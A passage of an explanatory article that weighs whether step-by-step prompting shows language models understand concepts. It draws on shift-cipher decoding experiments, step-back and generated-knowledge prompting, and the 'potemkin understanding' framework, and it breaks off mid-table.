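# Does step-by-step prompting show that language models understand concepts?

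## Ciphers, step-by-step prompts and the question of understanding

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. People often test whether a model understands a concept the way a teacher would test a pupil. They ask it to define the concept, describe the procedure that goes with it, work through an example and answer follow-up questions. The model's performance depends heavily on how the request is worded, and asking it to work in steps can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Researchers have studied this most closely with the shift cipher, a code that replaces each letter of a message with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet.

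In a typical dialogue, the questioner asks what a shift cipher is, and the model defines it correctly. The questioner then gives the model an enciphered word, and the model decodes it incorrectly. When the questioner tells it to go letter by letter, the model writes out each letter with its replacement and gets the right word.

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a shift cipher in separate queries. GPT-4o defined the cipher correctly and gave an example. Asked to encode "good deeds bring joy" with a shift of 6, it replied at once with "muut jkkjy hxotm puze", which is wrong in the first and last words. Asked to decode the correct version, it wrote an entry for each of the seventeen letters and recovered the phrase. These results are not strictly comparable, because the failure was in encoding and the success in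 decoding, and nobody had told GPT-4o to list the letters. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, made a cleaner comparison using only decoding. With an explicit letter-by-letter prompt, the older GPT-4 went from no correct words at most shifts to about a third correct on average.

There are three possible explanations for why the steps helped. The model may have understood the cipher all along but been unable to show it when it had to answer immediately, just as a child who knows long division may fail when asked to do it instantly in their head. The model may have needed the written lines to do the task, for example as a place to keep intermediate results. Or the lines may only have changed the text from which the model predicted its answer. Once "g, o, o, d" is written, "good" is a very likely next word, and predicting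 it doesn't require any idea of what a cipher is. This third explanation can't be complete, because the model still has to get each letter right. The three explanations are compatible, and much of the research is about how far each one holds.

### How a shift cipher works

Researchers name these ciphers by the size of the shift: rot-3 ("rotate by 3") moves every letter three places forward, and decoding moves it three places back. Prabhakar and colleagues give the example of FDW under rot-3. Three places before F is C, three before D is A, and three before W is T, so the message is CAT. If A counts as 0, B as 1 and so on up to Z as 25, the rule for decoding rot-n is

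original letter = (cipher letter − n) mod 26,

where "mod 26" means that the count wraps round from one end of the alphabet to the other.

Because the alphabet wraps around, someone can decode a shifted letter by counting in either direction. Rot-25, for example, turns CAT into BZS. Counting back twenty-five places from each letter recovers the word, and so does counting forward one (B to C, Z to A, S to T). The fewest places anyone has to count is therefore n or 26 − n, whichever is smaller, and this number is greatest when n is 13.

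Rot-13 is also the shift that people use most. Thirteen is half of twenty-six, so the same operation both encodes and decodes, and a reader needs only one rule. Users of the Usenet discussion groups took it up in the early 1980s to hide the punchlines of jokes and the answers to puzzles, and some forums still use it for spoilers. By the count of McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, rot-13 is about 60 times more common in Internet text than rot-2, and over 100 times more common than rot-12. Rot-3 turns up fairly often too, mostly in tutorials, because Julius Caesar is supposed to have used it. (Hence "Caesar cipher", another name for the whole family.)

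The cipher is a useful test because its rule is the same for every shift and every word. A person who decodes a rot-13 message has presumably learned the rule and could also decode a rot-12 message. A model that can decode the rot-13 message but not the rot-12 one has probably learned something narrower. Each answer is either right or wrong, and the experimenter can separately vary how common the shift is, how far one has to count, and whether the hidden word is ordinary English or nonsense.

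### What the model does with a prompt

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next word in passages of Internet text. The training process adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. A second, shorter phase teaches it to follow instructions. To answer a question, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats. Each new word depends on all the text before it, including the model's own words, which is why writing out steps can affect the answer.

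McCoy and colleagues argue that this origin leaves traces even in tasks that have nothing to do with prediction. Their argument starts from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

In words, how likely an answer is given the question depends on how well the answer fits the question and on how likely the answer is as a piece of text in its own right. That second factor, the output probability, ought to be irrelevant to a cipher, since only one original message fits a given ciphertext. But a model that has learned the fit imperfectly will leave several candidates open, and the output probability then favours whichever reads most like ordinary prose. (McCoy and colleagues don't say that a model calculates these two quantities. The rule describes the problem it has to solve.)

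In one example of this pull, GPT-4 received a rot-12 message whose original was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", and it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The answer is fluent but wrong, although its first four words have the right lengths and "not" is in the right place. Tom Griffiths, a psychologist and co-author of both cipher papers, told a seminar covered in Harvard Magazine's *Studying ChatGPT Like a Psychologist* that the contrast between rot-13 and rot-12 reveals "a very specific intelligence", fitted to problems the model has encountered before, rather than a general process of shifting letters. That is a fair reading of answers given without written steps, but it does not necessarily apply to answers given with them.

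Language models read and write tokens, chunks of text that are often several letters long and that reach the model as numbers. An explainer in The Conversation gives the example of "friendship", which ChatGPT receives as "friend" and "ship", represented by the numbers 6756 and 6729. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have evidently learned which letters their tokens contain. When McCoy and colleagues asked them to spell 1,000 words that are single tokens, both got more than 99% right. This counts against the explainer's conclusion that ChatGPT cannot really reason about letters, which would make a cipher an unfair test. Tokens may still make the work harder, so Prabhakar and colleagues kept the number of tokens constant by using only seven-letter test words that GPT-4 reads as exactly two tokens.

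### Standard and step-by-step prompts

Prabhakar and colleagues' standard prompt explains that rot-13 moves each letter thirteen places forward, gives a solved example ("fgnl" stands for "stay"), and asks only for the original of a new word. Their step-by-step prompt works through the same example letter by letter (f to s, g to t, n to a, l to y), then asks the model to decode the new word the same way. It also states that decoding means moving backward, which the model has to infer from the standard prompt. The step-by-step prompt therefore gives the model the procedure as well as time to work, and some of the gain may come from the procedure.

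The method goes back to Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few solved problems before the question they wanted answered. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. When the prompt gave only Roger's total, 11, the model answered a similar problem about a cafeteria's apples incorrectly, with 27. When the prompt spelled out that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11, the same model, without any retraining, wrote out the corresponding sums for the apples and reached the correct answer, 9. The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with a standard prompt. Wei and colleagues called the intermediate text a "chain of thought" because it mimics a person's step-by-step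 thinking, but they left open what computation produces it.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) then dropped the worked example. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, then gave it back its own text and asked for the final answer. One OpenAI model's accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. The added sentence did not consistently improve accuracy on commonsense questions.

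This version is the more interesting of the two for the question of understanding, because the added sentence contains no information about the task. Whatever produced the right answers must already have been in the model in some form. Kojima and colleagues took the result as a hint of "untapped" abilities, the first of the three readings above. But it fits the second about as well, since a model might hold all the pieces of a calculation and be able to combine them only by writing out the steps.

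Neither team was the first to have a model write out its working. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) credits Nye and colleagues with an earlier version, called "scratchpads", aimed mainly at computer programs. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a running list of such work, includes examples from 2020, when anonymous users of the forum 4chan had GPT-3 work through arithmetic in the voice of a fictional character.

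Developers have since trained some models, called reasoning models, to write long chains of steps without being asked. They usually do this by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out well). Even some ordinary chat models now write out steps unprompted, as GPT-4o did with its seventeen letters. For an informal test in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) sent several newer models a rot-13 message asking them to call the sender Christopher, without saying it was in code. Models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek all used the name. DeepSeek's written steps show it guessing rot-13, replacing the letters one at a time, and checking the words as they formed. This was a single message in the most common shift, so it is weak evidence about rot-12. Still, the failure in the opening dialogue occurred with particular models and prompts, and should not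 be taken as a fixed limit of the technology.

### What "understanding" will mean here

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, and their theories come later. As a working definition, to understand a concept is to have a cluster of abilities: to define it, recognise instances of it, apply it, explain it, and extend it to new cases. For the shift cipher, that means being able to

- say what the rule is;
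- notice that a string of gibberish is probably rot-13;
- decode a word;
- explain why twenty-five places back comes to the same thing as one place forward;
- cope with an unfamiliar shift, or with a made-up alphabet.

In people these abilities tend to occur together, so a teacher can test two of them and assume the rest. The definition is meant to leave open whether they also occur together in a language model, which has to be tested. It also allows for degrees of understanding.

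*Abstract concepts and metalingual definition* (Benzon, 2022) describes an early attempt to test most of the cluster in conversation, made in December 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Benzon asked ChatGPT what justice is and got a serviceable definition. In a fresh session, Benzon gave it a story in which a man rescues people from a burning office building while the press praises a chief executive who did nothing, and asked whether justice was being served. ChatGPT said it was not, gave the reason, and then rewrote the story so that the rescuer got his due. In a second dialogue, supplied by an acquaintance of Benzon's, ChatGPT was asked whether it is charity if someone gives money and gets something back. It replied that this depends on whether the giver expected a return. Asked about a recipient who says thank you, it answered that the gift is still charity unless the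 giver gave in order to be thanked.

Benzon concluded that ChatGPT had "a pretty decent command" of charity. The dialogues cover a lot of ground, and the question about thanks is a good one because answering it requires distinguishing a reward someone sought from one they simply received. The justice story is weaker evidence than it looks, because its text mentions a lack of "gratitude and fairness" and "the unfairness of it all", and a model could have given the right verdict by picking up on those words. Nobody repeated the questions with different wording or counted errors, and with justice it would be hard to agree on what an error was. A cipher is a much simpler concept, but a model's decoding can be checked against the correct text.

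Benzon also used the distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky made in 1965 between competence, which is what a speaker knows of a language, and performance, which is what the speaker actually says, including hesitations and broken-off sentences. Benzon quoted the computational linguist David Hays, who compared this to the difference between the blueprint of a bicycle and the skill of fitting the parts together in the right order. For a language model, competence is what the system can do in principle, and performance is what it does on a given test under that test's demands.

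Some failures are plainly failures of performance. When Sweigart sent the rot-13 message to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a safety filter flagged it and paused the chat, so we can't tell whether the model could have decoded it. A standard prompt is a less obvious case, but it also requires the model to produce the whole answer in one go, which is not part of the concept. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some versions of a task are harder for models than others, because a claim that models cannot do a task would have to hold under every way of prompting them. Successes can also be misleading. A model may decode "fgnl" because it has seen that string in its training data, not because it can shift letters.

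The distinction between competence and performance is easy to abuse, because anyone who attributes every failure to performance and every success to competence has a theory that no experiment can refute. It is fairer to specify in advance which demand is interfering, remove it, and see whether the errors disappear. Step-by-step prompting is roughly an attempt to do this, since it removes the demand for an immediate answer. But it also gives the model new text, and the version with a worked example supplies the procedure as well, so a better score alone does not show which of these changes caused the improvement.

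## Asking for a definition, and whether a correct one predicts correct use

The dialogue about the shift cipher opened with a request for a definition. Asking for one may help the model, because the definition becomes part of the text from which it predicts the rest of its answer. The definition also gives the questioner some evidence of understanding, since a pupil who can define a term has usually learned something about it. A definition could improve the answer without being evidence of understanding, or the reverse, and researchers have mostly studied the two separately.

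### Writing down facts or principles first

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, had one model write down relevant facts for another. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, wrote up to twenty short statements about each question, following five examples that the researchers had composed. For the gap in "penguins have ___ wings", their example was "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird." They deliberately avoided "Penguins have two wings", because it gives the answer away. A second model, usually Google's T5, then tried the question on its own and again with each statement in front of it. The final answer was the option that received the highest probability in any of these attempts:

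P(answer | question, all statements) ∝ max over m of P(answer | statement m, question),

where m = 0 stands for the question with no statement.

T5's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 72.5% on sentences with a missing number, from 39.9% to 47.3% on general commonsense questions, and from 44.9% to 55.0% on school science. The content of the statements mattered. When Liu and colleagues used random sentences from GPT-3 instead, accuracy on the commonsense questions fell to 21.8%. The statements also barely helped a model already trained on those commonsense questions, whose accuracy went from 85.2% to 85.3%.

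These gains don't show that a model does better by recalling its own knowledge, because the facts came from GPT-3 and T5 may have lacked them. On a development set of the missing-number questions, GPT-3 got 60.5% right when it answered directly, while T5 got 67.5% alone and 78.0% with GPT-3's statements. GPT-3 could apparently write down useful facts that it failed to use when it answered directly. But Liu and colleagues put its low score down partly to poor calibration, meaning that its probabilities were a bad guide to which option was right.

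In *Take a Step Back*, Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2023) came closer to what a teacher does by prompting a model to name the principle behind a problem and then use it to solve the problem. They called this step-back prompting. In one of their problems, the temperature of an ideal gas doubles and its volume grows eightfold, and the model has to find what happens to the pressure. The principle is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant and T temperature. With n fixed, pressure is proportional to T/V, so it falls to 2/8, or a quarter, of its original value.

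Step-back prompting, in which the model first names the relevant principle, raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-2L from 66.4% to 73.2% on high-school physics questions and from 70.9% to 81.8% on chemistry questions. Adding "Let's think step by step" didn't help in physics (65.0%) and helped less in chemistry (75.3%). The step-back prompt also contained a worked example and told the model to proceed in steps, so naming the principle may not explain the whole gain. But PaLM-2L scored only 61.5% in physics when given a worked example with written steps and no separate principle, which suggests that naming the principle helped.

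Step-back prompting helped GPT-4 much less. In physics, step-by-step prompting alone raised GPT-4's score from 69.4% to 82.9%, and step-back prompting raised it to 84.5%. The physics test had only 151 questions, so the 1.6-point difference between the two methods is two or three questions. In chemistry, the scores were almost the same, at 85.3% with step-by-step prompting and 85.6% with step-back prompting.

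Zheng and colleagues also examined the physics problems that PaLM-2L still got wrong after stepping back. It had named a wrong or incomplete principle in fewer than one in ten of them. In the rest, it made its mistakes later, mostly in reasoning or arithmetic. Naming the principle was the easier step for PaLM-2L, which needed only one example to learn how to do it and did no better with more.

More recent tests give less reason to ask for background first. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) compared eight prompting techniques on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, using the same models and scoring throughout. In the technique closest to generated knowledge, the model writes a background document about the question and then answers with that document in view. Eight models that were not running in a reasoning mode scored 47.2% this way and 48.3% when they gave only the answer, a difference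 small enough that two statistical tests gave conflicting results. Four reasoning models fell more clearly, from 70.8% to 67.9%. A plain step-by-step prompt raised the eight non-reasoning models to 52.7%, so working towards the answer helped them in a way that writing general information about the topic did not.

A background document is not the same as a definition, and it can include irrelevant material or a mistake that the model then follows. Preet and colleagues did not adapt their prompts to individual models, and they tested the technique only on models with downloadable weights and a few others, not on the leading commercial reasoning models.

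Giving a model a definition is different from asking it for one. *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?* (2025) tests how well models label what teachers do in classroom talk. It measures agreement using kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding definitions and examples to the prompt raised Claude 4.5 Opus from 0.48 to 0.58 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.38 to 0.57, but GPT-5 and o3 barely changed. The definitions and examples were added together, so it is hard to tell which helped. These labels also have technical meanings that nobody could guess from their names, so a definition may help the model identify which concept the questioner means. A model that can already define a shift cipher doesn't need that help.

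Extra instructions can also make answers worse. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), a step-by-step prompt with a set of strict rules beat a plain one by four points on GPT-4o but did worse on GPT-5. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) tabulates several studies in which newer models gained less from prompting techniques, or did worse with them, though Qwen models still benefited from worked examples. Overall, making a current model define a familiar concept before using it probably adds little to the answer, but that doesn't settle whether the definition is good evidence of understanding.

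### Keystones and potemkins

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) worked out when a few correct answers justify concluding that someone understands a concept. In their framework, X is the set of all strings relevant to the concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each string in X the value 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). Exactly one interpretation, f*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation that a human might hold, including mistaken ones.

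The argument depends on F_h being small. Suppose someone believes that a haiku, which has lines of five, seven and five syllables, has eight in the middle line. All of that person's haikus will be wrong in the same way, and one or two well-chosen questions will reveal the mistake. A keystone is a set of questions of this kind. Formally, it is a minimal set S of strings such that, for every f in F_h,

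if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*.

Anyone who misunderstands the concept in a way that humans do would get at least one question in S wrong. Exams for people depend on the same assumption, because they cover only a tiny fraction of the questions an examiner could ask.

A language model might misunderstand a concept in ways that no human does. It has potemkin understanding if its interpretation f agrees with f* on every string in a keystone but differs from f* on other strings. Each string on which they differ is called a potemkin, after the sham Potemkin villages. If F_l is the set of interpretations that models can hold, then keystones are a valid test for models when F_l = F_h, or even when F_l only lies inside F_h, since the models' mistakes would then all be human ones. If a model has potemkin understanding, its good exam results don't guarantee that it can use the concept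 elsewhere.

The framework makes an exam's assumptions clear, but it doesn't account for slips. Each interpretation gives every string one fixed value, whereas a person who knows what a haiku is can still miscount syllables. A model's wrong answer could likewise be a failure of performance rather than a lack of understanding. The formal definition also doesn't specify which questions make up a keystone for a given concept, so researchers have to identify them by studying people.

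Mancoridis and colleagues illustrate a potemkin with a rhyme. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB scheme the first and third lines rhyme, and so do the second and fourth. The researchers then asked it to complete a four-line poem in that scheme, whose lines ended in "out", "frost", a blank and "lost". The missing word had to rhyme with "out", as "about" does, but GPT-4o chose "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

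So GPT-4o could state the rule and could tell that these two words don't rhyme, but it didn't use either fact when it chose a word. The paper calls this combination irreconcilable with any answers a human would give, which seems too strong. A person in a hurry might pick "soft" because it suits a cat (the subject of the line) and sounds a little like "frost" and "lost", and then admit the mistake. It would be stranger if they kept making such mistakes when they had time to check. We can't tell from this example whether GPT-4o would do that, because it apparently supplied the word without writing out any steps. A follow-up test could have it list words that rhyme with "out" before choosing one.

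### How often models misuse what they can define

To find out how common such failures are, the team tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models were Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. Each model defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct. The models then had to use the concepts by classifying examples as genuine or not, generating new examples under set constraints, and editing examples so that they did or did not fit the concept.

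The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model got wrong, counting only concepts it had defined correctly. Overall it was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is not directly comparable with the other two, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled it to allow for guessing. Guessing at random gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, so after doubling, a rate of 1 means that the model did no better than chance. The adjustment is reasonable, but the result is easy to misread, since a rate of 0.55 means that the models misclassified about 28% of the examples.

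At least one critic has halved all three columns, which would bring generation and editing down to 20%. That is a mistake. In the caption to their breakdown by field, Mancoridis and colleagues state that they doubled the classification values to put them on the same range as the others. The numbers bear this out. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL both have a generation rate of 1.00 in game theory, with a standard error of zero. If the true rate had been one half, some answers would have been right and others wrong, and the standard error could not have been zero. Those two models failed every time, and the 40% figures stand. (One copy of the paper also prints the overall classification rate as 0.44, but the rates for the seven models average 0.55.)

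The table below gives the error rates by field. They are simple averages over the seven models, with the classification rates halved to undo the doubling.

| Field | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Game theory has the fewest errors in classification and by far the most in generation, while the psychological biases show the reverse. If the error rates measured only how well models grasp the concepts, we would not expect the order to flip between tasks. The different demands of the tasks probably explain this. To generate an example of Pareto optimality, an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, a model had to fill a three-by-three table of payoffs so that it contained an exact number of such outcomes, sometimes without repeating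 any number. Even a person who understood the idea well would want pencil and paper for this. To generate an example of a psychological bias, a model only had to write a suitable story that also avoided another bias, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this without error.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet nevertheless disagreed with the official labels in about 31% of the psychology classifications. The examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists decided by majority vote whether each writer showed, for example, naive cynicism. Such judgements are much less clear-cut than whether a word rhymes, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable differences of opinion. The overall editing figure mostly describes one field, because about four in five of the edits came from game theory.

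None of this explains the simpler failures. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, but then couldn't name a length that would complete a triangle with sides of 7 and 2 (anything between 5 and 9 works). It also explained what an uncle is, but wrongly answered a question about whether a small family with no nephews included an uncle and nephew. These tasks need very little calculation, and most people who could give the definitions would get them right.

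### Models that disagree with themselves

A model might misuse a concept because it has a mistaken but stable idea of it, like the person with the eight-syllable line, or because it has no stable idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models each write five examples and five non-examples of every concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own text and asked whether the text was an example of the concept. A model with a consistent misconception should classify the text as it did when writing it, so they counted any mismatch as incoherence.

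The average score was 0.22. This figure is also doubled, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. The rate varied widely, from 32% for GPT-4o and about 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to much lower rates for the reasoning models, at 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5% for o3-mini, a small OpenAI model. In game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than chance. For the less consistent models, this inconsistency is a problem for the framework itself, because a model that labels the same string valid and then invalid doesn't have a single interpretation f to compare with f*.

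A further test used no human graders for the new material. Whenever a model correctly answered a question from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, it had to write five more questions about the same concept and answer them. It also wrote a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then graded the answers, and the team counted a potemkin each time it rejected an answer meant to be right or accepted one meant to be wrong. In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they are third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong.

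The average rate here was 0.62, or 31% of the grades before doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues describe it as a lower bound on potemkins. They reason that a model that rejects its own answer has made a mistake in either answering or grading, and that when it wrongly accepts a bad answer, the test may miss the failure. But this assumes that every mismatch comes from misunderstanding the concept. Under the grading prompt, an answer passed only if it was completely correct, including the reasoning, so a strict grader could reject a sound answer over a minor detail. And if a planted error left an answer essentially right, accepting that answer was correct, but the test still counted a potemkin.

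This probably explains much of the odd result for o3-mini, which almost never contradicted itself about its examples (0.03) but had a self-grading rate of 0.66. The incoherence test required only short yes-or-no judgements about 32 well-known concepts. In the self-grading test, o3-mini had to invent questions across many subjects, answer them in free text, plant subtle but real errors, and grade everything strictly. It could be quite consistent about what counts as a slant rhyme and still do badly at several of these tasks. A model can also be consistently wrong, so a low incoherence score doesn't guarantee a low potemkin rate.

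The two measures don't rise and fall together across the other models either. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were by far the most incoherent, yet Claude had the lowest self-grading rate of the nine and GPT-4o the third lowest. If both tests measured the same lack of understanding, the same models should have done badly on both. The self-grading result is decent evidence that these models judged their own work unreliably, but it is much weaker as a minimum estimate of how often they misunderstood a concept.

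### People who can define but not apply

The comparison with people is the least tested part of the argument. Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as their keystone because "we have faith" in people who can define a haiku. They gave examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make, but they did not ask a group of people to define the 32 concepts and then attempt the same tasks. Without that comparison, nobody knows how much of the 40% error rate in generation is specific to language models.

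In physics, at least, a correct definition does not reliably predict correct use. Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer's Force Concept Inventory (1992) is a multiple-choice test about everyday situations that requires no calculation. One question describes a heavy truck colliding head-on with a small car. By Newton's third law, each exerts the same force on the other, but many students who can recite the law still answer that the truck exerts more. When the physicist Eric Mazur gave the test to his students at Harvard, one asked whether to answer according to what Mazur had taught or according to how they really thought about these things.

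The problem is widespread. In 1998 Richard Hake compared test results from about 6,500 students in 62 introductory physics courses. In traditional courses, students achieved on average only 23% of the possible improvement between the start and end of the course. In courses where they discussed problems and got immediate feedback, they achieved 48%. Hake did not measure whether the students could state the laws, but they had all just taken a course that taught those laws.

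So a correct definition is a poor keystone for people too, at least for some concepts. But the physics results also support part of the potemkin argument. Students' mistakes about forces follow a pattern. They tend to believe that the bigger or more active object pushes harder, and the test's wrong options are based on beliefs like this. Structured misunderstandings of this kind make an exam informative. But GPT-4o's choice of "soft" doesn't seem to reflect any alternative idea of what a rhyme is. The incoherence scores suggest that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lacked stable ideas of some concepts, but give little support to the same claim about o3-mini or DeepSeek-R1.

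Mancoridis and colleagues concede that one might not trust a student who can define the quadratic formula until the student has applied it a few times. They therefore simulated larger keystones, made up of a correct definition and up to four correct classifications, and counted a concept as understood if the model then answered all ten further questions correctly. The share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications added. They call this gain modest, but a few questions about use evidently add a good deal to what a definition shows. The share doubled, and the standard was hard to meet. A model that was right 90% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would answer all ten questions correctly only about 35% of the time.

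All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their error rates can't be assumed to hold for current models, which are far more capable. Models trained to reason were clearly more consistent, but they did not do better on every measure. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself less than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model from the same company, but made more editing errors (52% against 36%).

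A model's answers can also understate its abilities. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares two measures of grammatical knowledge, one based on the probabilities a model gives to text and the other on its answers to questions about grammar. The models generally did better on the probability measure. In the languages with the most training text, the gap in accuracy was 47 points for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 7 points for the largest, both before instruction training. Much of this gap may come from small models' difficulty with the question format, but a similar gap remained after instruction training. A bad definition therefore does not by itself show that a model cannot use the concept.

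## Decoding a cipher letter by letter: what the experiments found

A model that can define a shift cipher may still fail to decode one. The main decoding experiments, from 2023 and 2024, used models that are now old, but their results still help to separate several reasons why written steps might raise a score.

### Common shifts and rare ones

McCoy and colleagues took 100 ordinary sentences from an online news service, enciphered them with every shift from 1 to 25, and asked GPT-4 to decode them. The prompt named the shift, gave one short solved example and asked for the answer alone. An answer counted as correct only if the whole sentence matched the original. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences at a shift of 1, 76% at a shift of 3 and about half at a shift of 13, but fewer than 3% at every other shift. The older GPT-3.5 decoded 21% at a shift of 13 and none at any other shift.

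The most revealing case is rot-2, where GPT-4 got only 2% right. Someone who can count back one or three places can also count back two, so the difficulty of the shifts can't explain this pattern. How often people mention each shift online can explain most of it. McCoy and colleagues searched C4, a large collection of web text, for phrases such as "Caesar cipher" and "rot-13", and checked the results by hand. People mentioned shifts of 1, 3 and 13 most often.

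The match isn't perfect, because rot-13 was by far the most common shift in C4, but GPT-4 did better on rot-1 and rot-3. McCoy and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's training data, so they used C4 as a substitute. They suggest that the training data may have contained a different mixture of forum posts, where rot-13 is most common, and texts that explain ciphers, which mostly use rot-1 and rot-3.

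### The pull of likely text

In a second experiment, McCoy and colleagues kept the shift at 13 and varied how likely the correct answer was as ordinary text (its output probability). They replaced some words in the news sentences with less expected ones of the same length, then shuffled the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones. The enciphered versions were about equally improbable as text in all three sets, so the difference probably arose when GPT-4 produced the answer rather than when it read the question.

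The researchers also changed one word in each sentence to something similar but odd. When the correct answer was "of their owl", GPT-4 wrote "of their own". It turned "otters" into "others" and "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility". Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 produced the expected word more often than the correct one. McCoy and colleagues think people would probably make the same corrections, since psychologists have found that readers often repair an implausible sentence without noticing. These errors are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 didn't understand the cipher.

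GPT-4's errors were much worse at rare shifts. Its answers, including correct ones, were on average about three single-character changes away from the right sentence in rot-13 and about 68 away in rot-10. One rot-10 answer was the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. In rot-2, a sentence about a decision and the political climate became "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time", apparently because the prompt had mentioned ciphers and decoding. These answers were fluent but had almost nothing to do with the message, whereas a person who lost count in the alphabet would more likely produce gibberish or leave gaps.

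Asking for written steps raised the decoding scores substantially. But GPT-4 still did better at rot-1 and rot-3 than at rot-2, its accuracy still rose sharply at rot-13, and it still decoded likely sentences more often than unlikely ones. The steps appeared to make GPT-4 worse at encoding, where the correct output is gibberish. In informal trials, handling one letter per line worked better than shifting every letter in the sentence back one place in the alphabet at a time, which McCoy and colleagues had expected to work best because it would write out all the counting.

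A model can also write steps that look like a procedure without carrying it out. In one chat, GPT-4 correctly stated that decoding rot-10 means moving each letter back ten places, but it then decoded the first five letters as A, i, m, w and e instead of "Those". Its final answer began with "After", which matched neither its own steps nor the correct text. Asked to rate the question's difficulty from 1 to 10, it answered 1. Researchers have to score the steps and the answer separately to find out how often they disagree like this.

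### Seven-letter words and four prompts

Prabhakar and colleagues did this with single words. They joined three-letter tokens to four-letter tokens, which gave real words such as "mariner" and "shrines" and strings such as "xcbrouw". GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, then scored how likely each one was to fill the gap in a sentence beginning "The word is". The researchers sorted the words into five groups, from most to least likely, and tested GPT-4 on 100 from each group at all 25 shifts, so a full run of a prompt used 12,500 enciphered words.

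They compared four prompts. Two were the standard prompt and the letter-by-letter prompt already described, in which "fgnl" becomes "stay". The third turned decoding into arithmetic. It gave GPT-4 the position of every letter, from a = 0 to z = 25, and had it subtract the shift and convert the result back into a letter. For the letter f in rot-13, the working is

(5 − 13) mod 26 = 18, which is s.

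The fourth prompt used numbers instead of letters. GPT-4 received a sequence such as 5, 6, 13, 11 and had to apply the same formula to get 18, 19, 0, 24.

With the standard prompt, GPT-4 decoded nothing correctly at most shifts. When prompted to work letter by letter, it averaged 32% accuracy. It did better with the arithmetic prompt, and with numbers alone it was almost always right. Most of its remaining errors with numbers occurred because it reached the length limit before finishing its answer. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 showed similar trends with the standard and letter-by-letter prompts.

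Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had the core abilities that a shift cipher requires, and that it would have scored 100% if written steps had led it to follow the rule exactly. The number result alone doesn't quite establish this, because GPT-4 might subtract perfectly but not reliably know which letter comes thirteen places before q, and the number prompt doesn't test that knowledge. The arithmetic prompt is more informative because it supplies both the formula and the position of every letter. GPT-4 still made mistakes with it and still did best at rot-13. A system that was only carrying out the formula should not do better at one shift than another.

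### Four hypotheses and their curves

The researchers considered four ways a model might decode the cipher, each of which would produce a different relationship between accuracy and the size of the shift.

| Hypothesis | How the model decodes | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | Applies the rule exactly | 100% at every shift |
| Noisy | Applies the rule but may slip at each move | Lower when there are more places to count |
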